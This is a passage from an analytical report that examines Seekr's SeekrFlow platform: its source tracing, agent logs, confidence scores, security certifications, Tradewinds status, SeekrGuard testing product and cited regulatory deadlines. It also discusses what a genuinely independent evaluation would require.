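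Seekr's *Source tracing* overview overstates the feature, however, by saying that it lets customers "prove" that any answer came directly from their files. The feature proves only that the agent retrieved certain passages. If the agent retrieved 20 passages and used one, all 20 would be equally well documented, and their records would be the same if the model had ignored them and answered from memory. A fine-tuned model that answers without retrieval has no passages to trace.

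An auditor would therefore want both source tracing, which identifies exactly where a passage came from, and context attribution, which estimates whether the passage affected the answer.

### Agent logs

SeekrFlow divides each agent run into steps called spans. According to Seekr's *Observability* guide, spans record timing, model and token usage, and errors. Each span also has the ID of the step that started it, so a developer can reconstruct the order of events. Seekr says on its explainability page that customers can see the inputs and results of each step.

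Logs are useful for diagnosing failures. If the assistant missed the flood exclusion because its file search failed, the log should show the error, while context attribution could score only the sources the assistant received. A log query covers only the last 15 minutes unless the user sets a start time, so an investigator looking into last month's complaint may wrongly conclude that no log exists if they keep the default.

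Seekr also says that the logs capture reasoning steps. These show what the model wrote while working toward an answer, which can be informative, but even an accurate log of that reasoning may omit something that affected the model's decision, because the model may not have written it down.

Self-hosted customers may not have these logs. Two Seekr release notes from 2025 conflict on this point. One includes the agent observability platform in the self-hosted version, while the other, in *Release notes 2025* (2025), rules out tracing based on Logfire.

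The two would be compatible if the observability platform didn't use Logfire, but Seekr's technical reference *Query spans* describes the log entries as Logfire records, which suggests that the platform does use it. In Seekr's *Release notes 2026* (2026), the entries for the February and March 2026 self-hosted updates list training data attribution and other new features but don't mention that tracing has returned. Self-hosted customers probably lacked the full logs at the end of 2025 and may still lack them.

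### Confidence scores

Seekr says on its explainability page that every response comes with confidence scores, which indicate "the likelihood that a model's output is accurate or aligned with expectations". It has given different accounts of where such scores come from.

In its September 2024 launch post, Seekr wrote that the model critiques its own output and gives each token a score from 1 to 100. The browser colored the tokens so that users could see which ones needed checking. Two months later, Seekr added log probabilities, which it said quantify the confidence of a model's predictions. A log probability comes directly from the calculation that generates the text, whereas a self-critique is a judgment that the model produces when asked. Seekr doesn't say which of the two, if either, produces the current scores. Its August 2026 guide to testing models describes the influential training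 data view but no confidence score.

Neither measurement is the probability that a statement is true. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* explains that a log probability indicates how likely a token is given the text before it. A value of −0.105, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 0.90. If the insurer's assistant is choosing between "about" and "roughly", each might get a probability as low as 0.45 because either word would fit, whether or not the statement is true.

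Fine-tuning can make a model confidently wrong. If several training pairs say that cosmetics makers "must" register when the regulation says "should", training raises the probability of "must", and so would raise any score based on that probability.

A customer can test whether the scores are useful by collecting a few hundred answers, having an expert mark them, and grouping them by score. If answers that score around 90 are right about 90% of the time, and those around 60 about 60% of the time, the scores are well calibrated. Poorly calibrated scores could still help staff decide what to check first, as long as higher-scoring answers are right more often. Seekr's explainability page gives no results of this kind.

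## What outsiders have checked, and what they have not

Customers could run many of the tests described so far, but only once they have access to SeekrFlow. Until then, they have to rely on the certifications, awards and government endorsements on Seekr's website. Outsiders examined Seekr closely for some of these, but mostly looked at its data security or sales pitch.

### Security audits

On December 11, 2025, Seekr (2025) announced that it had achieved SOC 2 Type II compliance "across the company and all products". In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as who can open customer files and how staff respond to a break-in. A Type II audit covers how well those controls worked over a period of months, while a Type I audit covers a single date.

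According to Seekr's *FAQ* on its certifications, the audited controls cover security, availability and confidentiality. SOC 2 also has an optional category, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Seekr doesn't list it, and even an audit that included it probably wouldn't involve grading a language model's answers.

The details are in the auditor's report, which most companies share only with customers. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, published its own report, in which the auditor's opinion covers only security, for one service over one year. Seekr's customers can request documents through its *Trust Center*. They should check which period and services the report covers and whether the auditor found any failed controls.

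Seekr's other major audit was for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defense information. CyberRx, an authorized assessor, reviewed documents, interviewed staff and tested technical controls. Seekr says it met all 110 requirements for Level 2 and dates the certification to July 2026.

Seekr correctly says in the FAQ that CMMC "does not assess how an AI system behaves". Further down the same page, however, it says that every decision is traceable and every output explainable, and that the certification "independently verifies" this foundation. The certification doesn't verify either claim, since an assessor could confirm that only authorized staff can open the insurer's claims manual without asking the assistant about a flooded basement.

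The assessment also covered only the systems, processes and staff inside a boundary that Seekr defined. A customer that runs SeekrFlow on its own machines may rely on equipment and staff outside that boundary, so it should request the scope documents, which Seekr offers to provide.

Outside certification was to become the default for new contracts involving this kind of information on November 10, 2026, and Seekr presents its certification as putting it ahead of that deadline. On July 13 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended that phase. According to the department's *About CMMC* page, the program may now require only self-assessments. The 110 requirements still apply, and an outside assessment is still better evidence than a rival's self-assessment.

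### FedRAMP High and Impact Level 5

SeekrFlow became available on AWS GovCloud in September 2025, which Seekr (2025) said gave federal customers a faster way to buy it for "FedRAMP High and DoW SRG IL5 workloads". FedRAMP is the government's program for approving cloud services, and High was its strictest level. IL5, or Impact Level 5, is the Defense Department's highest level for unclassified data.

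Amazon holds both approvals for GovCloud. AWS's *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* lists the region as certified at Class D, the new name for High. AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* says the Defense Information Systems Agency has given GovCloud a provisional authorization for IL5.

An application on GovCloud inherits some of Amazon's protections, such as the physical security of the data centers, but that security wouldn't help if a flaw in SeekrFlow let one user read another's files. The application's owner still has to document the application's own controls, and a government official has to decide whether to authorize it.

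Seekr's 2025 wording is consistent with this, but in the FAQ Seekr goes further and calls SeekrFlow "accredited" for IL5 workloads, without naming who accredited it. An agency may have authorized its own installation of SeekrFlow, or Seekr may mean GovCloud's authorization. A buyer can check by asking for the authorization letter, which should name the system and the official who approved it.

Databricks (2024), whose data and AI platform also runs on GovCloud, more clearly describes its own FedRAMP High authorization and IL5 provisional authorization. FedRAMP's public marketplace lists that GovCloud product separately, with five agency authorizations.

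An agency that installs SeekrFlow in its own GovCloud account may not need Seekr to have a similar listing, because it can approve the software as part of its own system. The agency would then have to do more of the security review itself.

### "Awardable" on Tradewinds

Seekr also says the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office "evaluated and preapproved" SeekrFlow. This refers to Tradewinds, an online marketplace where defense agencies can find AI products. Seekr (2024) announced on July 31, 2024, that it had received "awardable" status there.

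To become awardable, a company submits a video of up to five minutes, which a panel scores. A product that passes has met the legal requirements for competition, so an agency can negotiate a purchase without holding another competition. This is useful for a small vendor, though it doesn't guarantee a sale.

Tradewinds (2023) published its scoring criteria in a handbook about a year before Seekr's announcement. The technology's viability counted for 35% of the score and its value to the department for 30%. The description of the problem, the description of the solution and the quality of the pitch counted for 10% each, and the introduction for 5%. Product maturity had a weight of zero. For viability, the judges considered whether the company presented a credible scientific basis, relied on proven technology and rebutted the alternatives, so they could give full marks without using the software.

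Tradewinds' more recent rules (2025) have different weights but still center on the video. Companies also state their FedRAMP status, impact level and any authorizations to operate, but the panel doesn't assess those answers. According to Tradewinds' *Frequently Asked Questions*, an interested agency can ask for a demonstration afterward, so a product can be awardable before any government buyer has tried it.

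Seekr says SeekrFlow scored in the "top percentiles" on most of the criteria. This suggests the pitch was strong, but only government users can watch the video. By November 2025, Tradewinds had counted 836 awardable solutions from 2,384 submissions, or about 35%. Companies that fail can revise their videos and try again, so the share that eventually passes may be higher.

"Preapproved" somewhat overstates this process, but Tradewinds encourages such language. Its *Awardable Vendor Media Kit* calls the badge "a symbol of excellence and trust" and says it shows buyers that Tradewinds has "assessed and approved" the product.

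### Awards, customers and partners

Seekr's fact page lists several honors from 2026, including places on the CB Insights AI 100, Fast Company's Next Big Things in Tech and a Newsweek ranking of startup workplaces. CB Insights chooses promising private companies, so its list is more useful to an investor than to someone checking an AI's answers. On the same page, Seekr tells chatbots how to describe it in a section called "Key Facts for AI Models", so a chatbot's praise may repeat the company's wording.

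Many of the people vouching for Seekr may believe what they say, but they have a commercial tie to it. The two testimonials on Seekr's *Department of War* page come from the chief executive of IMPRES, which resells SeekrFlow, and from Lisa Costa, a former Space Force technology chief who advises Seekr. The page also lists three advisory board members: Costa and two general partners at Danu Venture Group, which led the 2025 funding round. AMD's investment arm co-led that round, and AMD supplies the chips that SeekrFlow runs on, so AMD benefits as both an investor and a supplier if Seekr grows.

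Purchases are better evidence, because a customer has reason to look closely before spending its money. Seekr reports that Anderson Merchandisers selected it in July 2026 and that Murex did so in September. But companies usually announce a selection before they have used the product for long, so these announcements can't show how well it worked.

Seekr's list of its milestones through October 2026 includes no published outside test of SeekrFlow's accuracy or attribution. *Seekr Technologies Reviews*, the company's page on the large software review site G2, had no user reviews as of June 2026. Trade coverage such as ExecutiveBiz's *Seekr Introduces SeekrGuard for AI Model Evaluation* mostly restates the company's announcements. Banks and agencies may have tested SeekrFlow privately. Prospective buyers should ask Seekr to introduce them to a customer willing to share its results, including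 the failures.

### SeekrGuard

Seekr also has its own testing product, SeekrGuard, which scores AI models and agents. Seekr launched it in December 2025 and sells it with SeekrFlow or separately.

According to Seekr's *Test, evaluate, and certify AI models for trust*, the customer picks a hosted model or uploads one, then chooses test questions from public benchmarks or its own data. People or AI models score the answers for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and bias. The customer receives a test summary and a "Model Test Card", and can then export the model for deployment.

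Customers can also create a risk profile, which gives more weight to the failures that matter most to them. Seekr's product pages don't give the formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted average. Suppose the insurer tests two models and counts how often each one gives a wrong answer about coverage, reveals personal data or takes an unsuitable tone:

| | Wrong about coverage | Reveals data | Unsuitable tone | Risk with weights of 60/30/10 | Risk with weights of 40/50/10 |
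|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 2% | 20% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Model B | 6% | 10% | 5% | 7.1% | 7.9% |

Model B looks safer with the first set of weights, but Model A looks safer with the second, which puts more emphasis on privacy. The insurer can choose its own priorities, but a manager who sees only the final score wouldn't know that Model B reveals personal data in a tenth of the tests. The report therefore needs to include the underlying failure rates too.

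#### The case for testing on a customer's own data

Seekr rightly argues that public benchmarks don't measure what matters to a particular organization. A high score on a law exam doesn't show that a model can state how this insurer defines "escape of water". AI developers may also have trained their models on public benchmark questions, which inflates the scores. Private questions about the insurer's manual largely avoid both problems.

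SeekrGuard could also help a customer find out whether fine-tuning was worth the money. The insurer could put the same questions to its fine-tuned model and to an agent that uses the base model with retrieval.

#### When the builder is also the examiner

Seekr says that SeekrGuard "independently evaluates" models, and elsewhere calls it an "independent AI testbed". If a bank tests Llama as Meta released it, Seekr at least did not develop the model. But if the bank fine-tuned the model in SeekrFlow, Seekr may have supplied the training method, the test questions and the AI evaluator, and a poor score would reflect badly on Seekr's main product.

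Even if everyone at Seekr is honest and careful, the test could miss errors that it shares with the training data. In its launch post, Seekr says that SeekrGuard turns a customer's documents into test data using SeekrFlow's data engine, which also prepares training data. Suppose the engine produces a training pair that wrongly says factories "must" register under the cosmetics regulation. If the engine repeats that error in the test, the expected answer will also be "must", and the test will score the model's wrong answer as correct.

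To prevent this, the customer could ask someone who hasn't seen the training pairs to write questions from the original regulation, and use human graders or a judge model from another company. SeekrGuard lets customers add their own questions and evaluators, so it can be a good tool for an independent test if the customer controls both.

Seekr's use of "certify" is harder to defend. A certificate usually means that an outside body checked something against a common standard, as CyberRx did with Seekr's security. In SeekrGuard, customers choose their own criteria, so two banks could each have a "certified" model after testing for different things. The product pages don't mention a common pass mark.

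### What an independent test would require

Seekr cites two frameworks that set a higher standard of independence. The first is SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks on the risks of using models. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model and have enough authority to get it changed. The people who validate a model generally should not have built it or have a stake in its approval. This applies to purchased models too, so a bank can't leave validation to the vendor. The guidance predates today's language models by more than a decade, so a bank should confirm what its supervisor now expects for these models before relying on Seekr's references to SR 11-7.

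The second is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers. NIST doesn't certify products against the framework, so a vendor's claim that its product aligns with the framework is the vendor's own judgment.

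An independent tester of SeekrFlow would also need to publish the questions, model version, settings and grading rules so that others could inspect the method. A public document such as the cosmetics regulation would be a better basis than the insurer's confidential manual, because anyone could repeat the test. The tester should include the comparison with retrieval, check the attribution tools by removing sources and retraining, and run each test several times.

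The tester must also publish unfavorable results. Suppose a feature makes no difference, but each test has a 5% chance of making it look helpful by luck. Over ten independent tests, the chance of at least one favorable result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A vendor that could choose which results to publish could then advertise an improvement that didn't exist. Seekr would therefore have to give the tester access without keeping a veto over publication.

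Some outside testing of AI models already combines several evaluators. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, produces AI risk scores under the name RiskRubric. It is bringing in scanners from outside firms, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, and has added an index showing how much evidence supports each score. Firms that use different methods are less likely to overlook the same problem.

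But a rating of a base model would be only partly useful to a SeekrFlow customer. The insurer fine-tunes the model, which can weaken its safety training, and then gives it a manual, instructions and search settings that the original testers never saw. Only a test of the platform could show whether SeekrFlow garbled a table during document conversion or listed the right training pairs as influential.

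### The deadlines and policies Seekr cites

On a company information page, Seekr gives August 2026 as the deadline for complying with the EU AI Act's "general-purpose AI obligations". But the obligations began to apply in August 2025, and August 2026 is when the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. They fall mainly on the developers of general-purpose models, such as Meta and Mistral, although a company that substantially modifies a model can take on some of them.

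Seekr also lists August 2026 among the concerns of risk and compliance managers. The Act's duties for high-risk systems would matter more to a bank that uses AI to judge creditworthiness, or an insurer that uses it to price life or health cover. Those duties were due to begin that month, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, so the bank and the insurer would have until December 2027.

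Seekr also says that SeekrGuard supports "compliance" with the US AI Action Plan. The plan, which the White House published in 2025, recommends policies to federal agencies, including better ways to evaluate AI. It contains no requirements for private companies, such as banks, to comply with.
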